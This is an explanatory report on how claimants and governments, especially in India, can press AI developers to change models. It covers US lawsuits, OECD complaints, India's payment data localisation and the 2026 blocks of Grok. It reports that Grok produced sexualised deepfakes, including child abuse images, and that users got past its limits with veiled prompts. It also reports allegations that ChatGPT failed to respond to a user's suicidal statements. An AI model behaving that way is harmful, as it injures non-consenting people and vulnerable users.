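A claimant who sues OpenAI in California does not have to argue about jurisdiction or get an American judge to enforce a foreign order. The company's money, records and engineers are there, and a court can order it to change the model that people use in every country. American procedure also requires each side to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath before trial, so a claimant might learn whether a fault came from training, a hidden instruction or a filter.

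Foreigners can get some of that evidence without suing in America. A federal law, section 1782, lets a judge order a company in the court's district to produce evidence for a case abroad. Someone suing OpenAI in Delhi could therefore ask a federal court in San Francisco to make the company hand over its training records, although the judge may refuse.

Winning a case in the United States is much harder. Judges have narrowed most of the claims available to people harmed abroad, and the remaining claims work better for someone who has been injured than for someone who objects to the values built into a model.

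### Sent back to a foreign court

An American judge can dismiss a case that a foreign court could hear more conveniently, under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. The judge considers whether the foreign court could provide an adequate remedy, where the witnesses and evidence are, and which country has the greater interest in the dispute. The judge also gives less weight to a foreigner's decision to sue in America than to an American's.

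In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal. The Indian government sued the parent company in New York, but Judge John Keenan dismissed the case in 1986 in favour of India's courts, on condition that Union Carbide accept their jurisdiction. The company settled in India in 1989 for $470 million.

Most of the Bhopal evidence was in India, but the evidence about how OpenAI trains its models is in California. OpenAI's terms of use also send disputes there. Local evidence does not always keep a case in California, however. In 1991 the California Supreme Court upheld a decision to halt claims by Norwegian and Swedish families against a Californian maker of heart valves, so that the families could sue at home. OpenAI could similarly argue that Indian claimants should sue in India, now that the Delhi High Court has accepted jurisdiction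 over it.

### Statutes that stop at the border

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. Some statutes also expressly exclude foreigners. The main federal law against workplace discrimination, for example, does not cover non-citizens employed abroad, so a Dalit applicant in Pune could not use it against an Indian employer that relied on an American model.

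For about thirty years foreigners had a possible way around this in the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. A New York appeals court revived it in 1980 for a case about torture in Paraguay. The Supreme Court then narrowed it repeatedly:

| Case | Who sued | What the Supreme Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Sosa* (2004) | A Mexican doctor abducted to the United States | Courts may recognise new claims, but only rarely |
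| *Kiobel* (2013) | Nigerians who accused Shell of complicity in state violence | The statute does not reach violations outside the United States |
| *Jesner* (2018) | Foreign victims of attacks in the Middle East, against a Jordanian bank | Foreign corporations are not liable |
| *Nestlé* (2021) | Former child slaves on West African cocoa farms | General corporate activity in America is not enough |
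| *Cisco* (2026) | Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement | Courts may not create any new claims |

In the last of these, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (US Supreme Court, 2026), the claimants alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped China identify and arrest them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that only Congress may create such claims, partly because they affect foreign policy. The vote was six to three, according to FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims* (2026). The justices also held, eight to one, that a 1991 law letting torture victims sue their torturers does not cover companies or executives accused of helping the torturers.

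*Cisco* matters most to people whose governments use American technology to persecute them. If a foreign police force used an American model to pick out dissidents, those dissidents could no longer ask a court to create a claim against the developer under the 1789 statute. The ruling matters much less to someone complaining about caste stereotypes, because *Sosa* already required a clearly defined rule that nations generally accept, and no such rule covers which surname a chatbot gives an engineer.

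### The Rohingya suit

The *Cisco* ruling left ordinary state-law claims, such as negligence, in place. Rohingya refugees living in the United States brought such claims against Meta, Facebook's owner, in a California state court in 2021. The Rohingya are a largely Muslim minority from western Myanmar, and soldiers and civilians had driven the claimants from their homes. The refugees asked for at least $150 billion, according to the Ninth Circuit in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026).

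The claimants alleged that Meta had arranged for phones sold in Myanmar to come with Facebook installed but employed too few competent moderators there. They also alleged that its algorithm promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that this encouraged users to write more of them. They called Facebook a defective product.

Meta moved the case to a federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it because the claimants had missed a two-year deadline. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The judges held that recommending users' posts counts as publishing them, even when an algorithm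 makes the recommendations.

The claimants tried to avoid Section 230 by asking the court to apply Myanmar's law, which has no similar protection. California's rules require a judge to compare each country's interest in having its law applied. The claimants' expert could not find any case in Myanmar about a social media company. One of the two statutes he cited dealt with electronic signatures and data storage, and the other with threats and bullying over telecommunications networks. The judges accepted that Myanmar had a real interest in protecting its people, but found that its laws did not sufficiently express that interest.

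Citizens of a country with a clear statute making platforms liable would have a better argument, but they might still lose. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the main opinion, wrote separately that state rules can never replace a federal statute with foreign law. The other two judges did not decide that point, and Internet Cases' *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument* (2026) concludes that future claimants could try again.

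The refugees' argument about Facebook's reporting tool might have gone further. People could post in Burmese, but the tool for reporting posts was only in English. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2025 that Section 230 does not bar some claims about reporting tools. But the refugees' lawyers mentioned the problem only once in their opening brief, and the judges treated the argument as abandoned. Outsiders could also have easily checked whether Facebook complied with an order to provide a Burmese reporting tool.

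All three judges thought the court's earlier decisions had stretched Section 230 too far, and the claimants asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. Meta opposed the request in June, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), dated 1 November, does not list the case among those accepted for rehearing. The law professor Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* (2026) that winning on Section 230 would not be enough, because the ruling on the deadline still stands.

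### A developer's right to free speech

Section 230 is a weaker defence for the developer of a language model, because the model writes its own answers. Stan (2026) reported in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had rejected the defence in cases about chatbots. But a developer that accepts the answers as its own can argue that the First Amendment protects them as speech.

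In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that platforms make "expressive choices" when they use their own guidelines to select and order posts. Judge Marsha Berzon relied on that reasoning in the Rohingya case. She argued that if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, Section 230 should not protect it, because the section covers only content that other people provide. A claimant who won that argument would still have to overcome the First Amendment. American courts can award damages for some kinds of speech, such as defamation, but can seldom order a company to express a different opinion.

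Eight writers and video producers who supported democracy in China sued the Chinese search engine Baidu in New York for leaving their work out of its results. Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case in 2014, holding that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice of political results as editorial judgment.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat the output of Character.AI's companion chatbots as protected speech. The company later settled. A developer's claim to free-speech protection is probably strongest where its behaviour document sets out what the model should say, as OpenAI's does for moral questions, and weaker for something like a caste stereotype that nobody at the company chose.

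### Foreigners who have sued AI developers

Kristie Carrier, a Canadian, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco state court on 11 June 2026 over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter, Alice. Global News (2026) reported that she alleges Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times. According to JURIST's *Canada mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026), she says that the system did not flag these conversations and that ChatGPT failed to advise Alice to seek help.

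OpenAI already faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Allan Brooks, another Canadian, had sued in California in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him into a delusion that he had made a major mathematical discovery.

Carrier's case avoids several of the obstacles that defeated the Rohingya plaintiffs. Her claims include negligence and product liability, which do not depend on the Alien Tort Statute, and she is complaining about text that ChatGPT itself generated. OpenAI could still argue that a Canadian court should hear the case.

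People who object to a model's values usually cannot show the injury they need to sue. US federal courts require a claimant to have suffered concrete harm, and California's unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. A model that names an imaginary engineer Sharma causes no such harm or loss. A real applicant who could trace a rejection to the model would meet these requirements more easily.

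Still, an injury case can change a model's values. How a model responds to a suicidal user is one of its stable tendencies, and Carrier wants to change it. She has asked the court to order OpenAI to give users a range of safeguards by default, according to her lawyers' statement, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mother of ChatGPT Victim Sues OpenAI* (2026). If a judge granted this without limiting it to one country, Indian users could benefit too. But OpenAI could also settle for money alone and leave the model unchanged.

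### American officials and Grok

State attorneys general can enforce consumer protection laws without having been harmed themselves. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia filed separate suits over Grok, which some foreign governments had already blocked. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Grok's operators promoted it as safe but failed to stop it from generating sexualised images of people without their consent, including images of child sexual abuse. Rayfield, Oregon's attorney general, said the company treated the lack of safeguards as a feature and advertised it as "spicy mode".

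*Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court orders to end the practices. xAI could comply by retraining Grok for all users or by filtering requests only in the two states. A single safeguard everywhere would be simpler, especially if more states sued, but neither attorney general has a duty to protect people in India.

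Section 230 has not kept state attorneys general out of court. In August 2026, the Daily Journal reported, the Ninth Circuit let several of them take Meta to trial over social media addiction. In the decision under appeal, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had found that Section 230 narrowed the states' claims but did not bar them all. In June of that year, Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI.

Foreigners cannot make a state attorney general sue, but their relatives and allies in America can press for a lawsuit. Dalit organisations in New Jersey could take evidence of caste bias in hiring tools to their attorney general, who has a reason to protect job applicants in the state. They would first have to show that state law covers caste. In 2023, California's governor vetoed a bill to ban caste discrimination, saying that existing law already prohibited it. If a state won and the developer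 corrected the model's parameters, applicants in Pune would benefit too.

### Complaints to the OECD's contact points

People who cannot show an injury can still complain under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The guidelines are recommendations for companies from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and about fifty governments have signed up to them. They cover human rights, and under a 2023 revision, companies should look for and address harm from technology they develop or sell.

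Each government runs a national contact point to handle complaints. A person, trade union or campaign group with an interest in the matter can file one, without paying a fee. The complaint normally goes to the country where the problem arose. India has not signed, so an Indian group would complain about OpenAI to the American contact point. The process has three stages:

1. The contact point decides whether the complaint deserves further examination.
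2. If so, it offers mediation, which the company can refuse.
3. It publishes a statement describing any agreement or explaining why there was none, often with recommendations.

The guidelines are recommendations, so a contact point cannot fine a company or order it to change a model. Some contact points do say whether a company met the guidelines. In 2015 the British contact point ruled on a complaint from campaigners that Bahrain had used Gamma International's surveillance software against activists. It found that Gamma's approach did not meet the guidelines' human rights standards, but could not establish whether the company had supplied Bahrain. The American contact point has traditionally not ruled on whether companies breached the guidelines.

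Rohingya youth groups also filed an OECD complaint against Meta, which had reached the American contact point by 2022. A similar complaint about caste could put a developer's answers on record or lead to talks about testing, though the company can walk away if it dislikes the proposals.

### Chinese developers

The OECD guidelines also apply to foreign companies operating in countries that have signed them. A user in Germany could therefore complain to the German contact point about DeepSeek, even though China has not signed.

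Foreigners can also sue in China, where they generally have the same procedural rights as citizens. DeepSeek's terms of use specify Chinese law and the courts in Hangzhou, where the company is registered. A claim over a false statement about a named person would fit Chinese law better than a claim over the model refusing to answer political questions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a claimant who wanted DeepSeek to criticise the government would be asking a judge to order something the rules forbid. The same rules prohibit discrimination and require companies to handle complaints, but they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

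Suing a Chinese developer in America raises the same problems as the Baidu case. China's authorities refused to deliver the court papers, saying delivery would infringe the country's sovereignty, and Baidu then won on free-speech grounds. Someone with the necessary skills and computing power could more easily download one of DeepSeek's open-weight models and train it to answer differently.

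## India's data localisation rules

A government can make a foreign company change without suing it by imposing a market-access condition, a requirement the company must meet to keep operating in the country. India tried this twice with data localisation. In 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. It later barred three American card networks from taking new customers until they complied, and all three did. Over the same years, the government proposed requiring every company to keep a copy of Indians' personal data in the country, but later dropped most of the proposal.

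### The card companies

India's central bank supervises payment companies under a 2007 law. The whole of the Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018), issued on 6 April, fits on about a page. Companies had to do three things:

- Store the full details of every transaction "in a system only in India" within six months.
- Report by 15 October 2018 that they had done so.
- Submit an audit by the end of the year, carried out by an auditor from the government cybersecurity agency's list and approved by the company's own board.

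If a payment crossed a border, the company could also keep data on the foreign part abroad. The central bank said it required local storage because it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data.

American Express, Mastercard and Visa stored and processed Indian transactions outside the country, and they lobbied together against the order. According to The Wire's *India resists lobbying by US payment firms*, they wanted to keep back-up copies abroad and argued that the word "only" in the order would weaken their global fraud detection systems. They also feared that other large countries would copy India. In a letter of 3 May, the US-India Business Council, a lobby group, asked for a "reversal or an indefinite stay". The central bank told the companies to comply instead of complaining.

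The order cost Indian competitors much less because the payments company Paytm and the card network RuPay already kept their data in India. Paytm and American companies both belonged to the Payments Council of India, an industry body, and NDTV carried a report that the lobbying set Paytm against the other members.

The finance ministry was more sympathetic to the American companies. At a June meeting with the central bank and card company executives, the ministry suggested letting the companies store data abroad as long as they kept a copy in India, according to minutes described in Shah and Kalra's *India proposes easing local data storage rules for foreign payment firms*. This would have removed the companies' main objection. But Subhash Chandra Garg, who chaired the meeting, said the final decision belonged to the central bank, according to NDTV's *India Says Storing Copies of Foreign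 Payment Firms' Data a Likely Solution*.

In October the central bank told the companies that it would neither extend the deadline nor let them keep copies abroad. Three days before the deadline, two US senators, John Cornyn and Mark Warner, wrote to Prime Minister Narendra Modi to ask for a "light touch" (Kalra, 2018, *US Senators Urge India to Moderate Stance on Data Localisation*). WhatsApp, which was still waiting for permission to offer payments to all its Indian users, announced that week that it had already built a system to store payment data in India, according to Scroll.in's *Two US Senators urge PM Narendra Modi to adopt ‘light touch’*.

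The dispute continued into 2019 as part of a wider quarrel over trade. The United States withdrew trade privileges from India, and India raised tariffs on some American goods. On 17 June the commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, met technology companies, and Mastercard's chief executive joined by video. The central bank's representative promised to "look into" the companies' concerns (Kalra and Kumar, 2019, *India to review data storage rules that irked U.S. tech firms*). That month, unnamed Indian officials told Reuters that Washington was considering a cap on skilled-worker visas for countries that forced companies to store data locally (Scroll.in, *US tells India it is considering cap on H-1B visas*). The State Department denied having such a plan.

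The Reserve Bank of India clarified its order on 26 June in *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019). Companies could process Indian payments abroad, but they then had to bring the data back to India and delete it abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. If a customer later disputed a payment, staff abroad could look up the record in India but could not keep their own copy.

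Companies could therefore keep using their foreign processing systems, which mattered a good deal to them, but they still could not keep copies of domestic payment data abroad. In *Cross Border Transaction Data* (2019), India's Ministry of Finance told Parliament that the clarification had not changed the localisation rules. This was a fair description, because the 2018 order had covered storage and had never expressly banned processing abroad.

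### The bans

The Reserve Bank of India did not publicly punish any card network until 2021, more than two years after the deadline. In April it barred American Express and Diners Club from adding new domestic customers as of 1 May (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks*, 2021). In July it did the same to Mastercard, which it said had had "considerable time and adequate opportunities" to comply (Reserve Bank of India, 2021). It did not ban Visa. Existing customers of the three barred networks could keep using their cards.

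Mastercard had the most to lose because it and Visa were the leading networks in India. Kalra (2021) obtained emails in which an American trade official, Brendan Lynch, called the bans "draconian" and wrote that Mastercard was putting on a "full court press" in Washington. Indian banks that issued Mastercard cards had to find another network for new customers and feared losing income in the meantime. Mastercard sent the central bank an additional audit report before the ban was due to start, but the ban went ahead.

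All three companies eventually satisfied the central bank. Diners Club could take new customers again after about six months, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd* (2021). The bank lifted Mastercard's ban in June 2022, after almost 11 months (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). It lifted American Express's ban that August, after nearly 16 months. American Express attributed the decision to its "significant local investments in technology, infrastructure, and resources", in a statement quoted in East & Partners' *RBI Approves American Express Card Issuance in India*.

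The central bank's announcements cited "satisfactory compliance" but gave no details of the audits. The public has no independent way to check whether the companies deleted the copies they held abroad.

### A rule for all personal data

The government had meanwhile asked a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to draft a general data protection law. The committee was at work when the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in August 2017, and it produced a draft in July 2018. The localisation clause then changed at almost every stage:

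| Stage | What had to stay in India |
|---|---|
| Draft bill, July 2018 | A copy of all personal data. Companies could process "critical" data only in India. |
| Bill, December 2019 | A copy of sensitive data, such as health, financial and caste data. Critical data as before. |
| Parliamentary committee's report, December 2021 | As in the 2019 bill, plus copies of sensitive and critical data that foreign companies already held abroad. |
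| New draft, November 2022 | No general duty to store data in India, but companies could send it only to countries the government had approved. |
| Act, August 2023 | No general duty. Companies can send data to any country unless the government restricts it. |
| Rules, November 2025 | Whatever categories the government chooses, for large companies it designates. |

The Srikrishna committee's own members disagreed about the first version of the rules. Rathee reported in June 2018 that some wanted a more open system. One of them, Rama Vedashree, who ran a data security body set up by the Indian software industry, dissented from the localisation clause in the final report.

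The draft was also vague. PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi institute that analyses legislation for members of Parliament, pointed out in its briefing *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018* that the draft did not define the "serving copy" that companies had to keep. The term could have meant a live duplicate of every record or an occasional back-up, and a live duplicate would cost far more. The draft also left the government to decide which data counted as critical. Lobby groups for Facebook, Amazon and Google objected, and the two senators criticised the draft in their letter complaining about the payments order.

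By December 2019 the government had dropped the requirement to keep a copy of ordinary personal data in India. CUTS International's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* (2019), a statement from an Indian consumer research group, noted that many civil society organisations had opposed strict localisation, and gave the group's own research some of the credit for the change. American companies had lobbied for the same change and had much better access to ministers, so it is hard to tell how much the consumer groups contributed.

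A joint committee of both houses of Parliament then spent two years on the bill and moved instead towards stricter localisation. During that time the government banned many Chinese apps and pushed harder for localisation, as the Indian law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas (2021) observed. In its report, the committee asked for copies of the data already abroad and a plan to move gradually towards localisation. Law.asia described the localisation proposals as among the committee's most contentious and cited concerns from Meta.

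In August 2022 the government withdrew the bill, mainly citing the large number of changes the joint committee wanted. Companies had lobbied hard against localisation, but the bill also covered social media, state surveillance and non-personal data, so their lobbying may not have been decisive. Companies continued to lobby after the withdrawal. In February 2023 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American lobby group for technology companies, listed 20 Indian barriers to digital trade, five of which were restrictions on data flows or localisation rules (CCIA, 2023).

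That August, Parliament passed an Act that lets companies send personal data anywhere the government has not ruled out. The Act leaves stricter rules for particular sectors in force, including the payments order. Rediff (2026) reported that the US Trade Representative was still complaining about both the Act and the order in 2026.

Localisation returned in January 2025, when the government published draft rules for carrying out the Act. The draft let the government stop some companies from sending certain data abroad. CCIA (2025) warned that the rules could amount to "de-facto data localization", but the government kept this power in the final version that November. It applies to "significant data fiduciaries", companies the government singles out for reasons such as how much personal data they hold. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued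 Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*, the government can choose the restricted categories of data after taking expert advice.

The rules do not specify any categories of data, and this part of them takes effect on 13 May 2027, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Companies therefore face a much smaller duty than the 2018 draft proposed, and at present they face none. But the government could later choose almost any category without going back to Parliament, and it could ban sending that data abroad entirely. The 2018 draft would usually have allowed transfers as long as a copy stayed in India.

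### Why the payments order held

The central bank could issue the payments order and enforce it alone. The finance ministry wanted a softer version and American officials wanted it withdrawn, but the ministry left the decision to the central bank. The general localisation rule needed a new regulator, a majority in Parliament and the agreement of ministers, who were also negotiating over trade. Under *Bill No. 373 of 2019* (Inside Privacy, 2019), the planned Data Protection Authority could have inspected companies' records and given them binding instructions. Companies that broke the transfer rules would have risked fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. Parliament never created the authority, so companies never faced these fines.

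Payment networks need the central bank's authorisation to operate in India. Withdrawing it would have cut off millions of Indian cardholders, so the companies might reasonably have doubted that the central bank would do it. The ban on new customers was easier to impose and maintain because existing cardholders could still use their cards, while the companies lost more business each month.

An auditor could also check compliance. It is fairly simple to confirm that a complete record exists in Mumbai, but harder to confirm that no copy remains on a server elsewhere. The general bill would have covered everyone from hospitals to small online shops, many of which used foreign cloud services, and nobody knew precisely what an auditor would look for.

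Although the card companies had worried that India would set a precedent, they could also comply by building a system for India and leaving their business elsewhere unchanged. They might have fought longer against an order to change their global systems.

These conditions only partly hold for a language model. A foreign developer does not need a licence from the central bank to offer a chatbot in India, but an Indian bank that uses the model to assess loan applications needs one to lend. The central bank could require lenders to run paired tests with Dalit and dominant-caste surnames, and stop them from using any model that fails. The developer could then decide whether keeping those customers was worth correcting the model, and whether to do so only for India. Governments have since tried to regulate models' behaviour more directly, through AI-specific rules and blocks.

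### Was localisation worth having?

Indian police had the most practical reason to want data localisation, because American companies hold much of the data they need for investigations. American law generally stops these companies from giving the contents of messages directly to a foreign government, so Indian police have to ask the American authorities for help through a slow treaty process. The Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, described localisation as an attempt to solve this problem. But an American company remains bound by American law even if it moves its servers to India, as PRS Legislative Research pointed out about the 2018 draft. The Srikrishna committee itself had acknowledged the possible conflict of laws.

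Since 2018 the United States has been able to sign agreements that let another country's police request data directly from American companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American think tank with an office in Delhi, advised India to write its own model for such an agreement so it would not have to accept another government's terms. This looks like a better answer to the problem than localisation, which could make an agreement harder to reach because the American law favours partners that support the free flow of data. The Observer Research Foundation called local storage rules a potential "deal-breaker".

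The central bank had a stronger case for access, because it was asking for records from companies it already supervised. But the need for access does not explain why the data had to be stored only in India, since, as Garg observed, a copy there would give local authorities all the information they needed. To justify deleting the foreign copy, the central bank needed another reason, such as keeping the data away from foreign governments and companies.

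The Srikrishna committee defended local storage partly on grounds of sovereignty. It wanted to "secure the critical interests of the nation state", as quoted in The Caravan's *Data Localisation and the RTI Act*, and to prevent foreign surveillance. Its draft would have done little about surveillance, because for most data it required only a copy in India and let the original stay abroad. Storing data only in India offers more protection, though American authorities can still order an American cloud company to hand over data it keeps in another country. IT for Change, an Indian research group, argues that developing countries need some control over data flows to enforce their own privacy laws.

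Supporters also expected localisation to help Indian industry. PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019* lists local data centres among the benefits the Srikrishna committee foresaw, and the committee also thought local data would help Indian AI research. Shamika Ravi, an economist who advised Modi, called localisation India's "long-term strategic and economic interest". During the card bans, Sanjay Raut, a member of the upper house, asked whether the government would encourage domestic card companies, according to India's Ministry of Finance (2021). A data centre creates some business, but Indian AI developers would not automatically get access to the data stored in it, and an Indian company that rents cheap computing abroad would have to pay more.

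Nobody produced a reliable figure for the cost. The card companies, through unnamed sources, put it at "millions of dollars" but gave no breakdown. In 2014, four years before the Srikrishna draft, the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, used a simulation to estimate that requiring localisation across the whole economy would reduce India's GDP by 0.8%. It did not estimate the effect of a rule limited to payments.

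The companies' argument about fraud is plausible, since a thief may test a stolen card in one country and use it in another. But Indian card fraud was small. The central bank recorded 57,411 cases worth $43 million in the three years to December 2017, while Indians made $52 billion of card transactions in March 2018 alone. Even double the fraud would have been tiny compared with the value of the payments. The 2019 clarification also let companies examine transactions abroad for up to a day, although they could not build up a long transaction history there.

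Campaigners worried more about surveillance by India's own government. The digital rights group SFLC.in warned in *Our comments draft data protection bill* of governments' "insatiable appetite" for attributing every human action to someone. A copy of data kept in India is easier for Indian agencies to reach, so it needs legal protection from them. Later versions of the legislation weakened that protection. The 2018 draft exempted national security work only where a separate law authorised it, but the 2019 bill let the central government exempt any of its agencies from the rules, and the 2023 Act kept a similar power.

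### Did the public have a say?

Ordinary Indians had almost no part in the payments order. The central bank issued it without warning the companies or cardholders. Officials and executives met afterwards, and the companies could also ask senators and trade officials in Washington for help. A cardholder who thought Mastercard was mishandling her data could not use the order to bring a claim against the company. A cardholder who preferred a company that kept a back-up abroad could not ask the central bank for an exemption either.

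People had more opportunity to comment on the general law. The Srikrishna committee published a paper for consultation in 2017, and groups such as SFLC.in and the Centre for Internet and Society sent detailed responses to the draft that followed. The government narrowed the localisation clause, which both companies and many campaigners had disliked, but it also widened the exemption for its own agencies, a change that mainly troubled campaigners. This is only one bill, but it suggests that the government was more likely to act on campaigners' objections when foreign companies shared them.

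The government also invited comments on the 2025 rules, as Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* notes. But it promised to keep them confidential, so outsiders can see only what contributors choose to publish and cannot easily tell whose objections the government accepted.

### Moving data without changing decisions

The payments order determined where Mastercard kept its records of Indians' purchases. The central bank did not use it to change what Mastercard charged shopkeepers, which payments it blocked as suspicious or how it dealt with complaints. An auditor could certify that the company had complied without examining any of these decisions.

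Localisation would also do little about caste bias in a language model. The 2018 draft and the 2019 bill both classed caste as sensitive personal data, so a company that recorded its customers' castes would have had to keep a copy of those records in India. But a model can guess caste from a surname without such records, wherever the user's data is stored.

Since 2025, OpenAI has let some business customers in India store their data there. An employer that uses this option can keep every résumé on an Indian server, but the model will assess a Dalit applicant just as it would if the résumés were in California.

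## Blocks, orders and laws aimed at AI models

A government can also demand that a model's output change, and block access until it does. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs. Musk's companies restricted Grok within days, and by 1 February all three countries had restored access or begun to. Reporters who tested Grok that month found that it still made many sexualised images of people who had not consented.

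In a typical block, the regulator finds that a product breaks local law, then orders the company to fix the problem or orders internet providers and app stores to cut the product off. The regulator and the company negotiate over what changes would be enough, the company makes them, and the regulator restores access. The regulator doesn't need help from a court in the developer's country, because the internet providers are local. But before restoring access, it has to decide whether the changes work, which is difficult because it may have only the company's word for it.

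### Grok in January 2026

xAI offers Grok through its own app and website, and also inside X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs with requests such as "remove her clothes", and Grok posted the results in public. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

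The French government called Grok's sexual images "clearly illegal" on 2 January and raised a possible breach of the EU's Digital Services Act, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported. That law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January.

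Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective safeguards. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Malaysia blocks Grok AI over sexual content and misuse*, X's replies relied on users to report bad images, and the regulator objected that this ignored the risks in the tool's design. User reports also come too late to stop an image from being made and shared.

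On 9 January X limited Grok's image features to paying subscribers. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI, called this a "scam", according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January but left Grok online in Britain.

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes the stronger restrictions X announced on 14 January. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users. It also stopped users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The first change therefore applied worldwide and the second only in some countries, which X did not list.

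The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January, two days after that announcement. According to a government statement quoted by Black Belt News Network, xAI then made a further pledge to modify the tool "specifically for the local market" and remove the features that allowed deepfakes. The ban ended on 21 January. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes an official as saying that his agency had checked the safeguards and that "we are satisfied".

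Malaysian officials met X's representatives the same day. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported that they restored access on 23 January because X had "confirmed" that the safeguards were in place. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, based on a letter in which X promised stronger technical safeguards and tighter internal policies. Its communications ministry told the news agency ANTARA that it would keep verifying these measures and could block Grok again.

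It is hard to credit any one government with the worldwide change. California's attorney general opened an investigation the day X announced the change, and several European governments were threatening action. But the blocks came first, and they meant that X was losing users as well as facing a public scandal. The process was also much faster than the Aadhaar litigation, with twenty days between Malaysia's first notice and the return of access.

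### What tests found afterwards

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and often told it that the person had not consented. In one case a reporter said that a colleague was self-conscious about his body because someone had abused him as a child, and Grok still produced pictures of him in a small bikini. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

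| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The drop between the two rounds is small enough to be due to chance. Grok's public account on X had stopped producing the images in such large numbers, so the restrictions reduced the most visible abuse. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so refusing was technically possible.

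None of the reporters was in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines, so the tests cannot show whether Grok behaved better there. The three governments said they had received promises or made checks, but no published figure shows how often Grok refuses requests in Malaysia. An inexpensive paired test in Kuala Lumpur and London, using the same photographs and prompts on the same day, would have shown whether Grok behaved better in Malaysia than in Britain.

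In June WIRED still found dozens of sexualised images and videos on xAI's image service, including photorealistic pictures of famous women. Users had learned to get round xAI's limits with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). By then, Canada's privacy commissioner had reached a preliminary view that xAI might have broken the law by not building in safeguards from the start, and had seen no evidence that the new safeguards worked.

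### Britain and the EU take longer

Ofcom could investigate Grok only where the Online Safety Act applied. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act mainly regulates services where users share material with each other, search services and pornography. A chatbot that answers one person in private therefore largely falls outside it. Ofcom could investigate images that Grok posted on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app.

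Ofcom did more of its own checking than the South-East Asian governments announced. It sent X legally binding requests for information and, according to Digital Policy Alert, planned a "behavioural audit" of Grok on X for February and March, using its own accounts and devices. By 14 October, when Ofcom last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had still not reached a finding, though it had found a separate fault that let some accounts see pornography without an age check, which X fixed at once.

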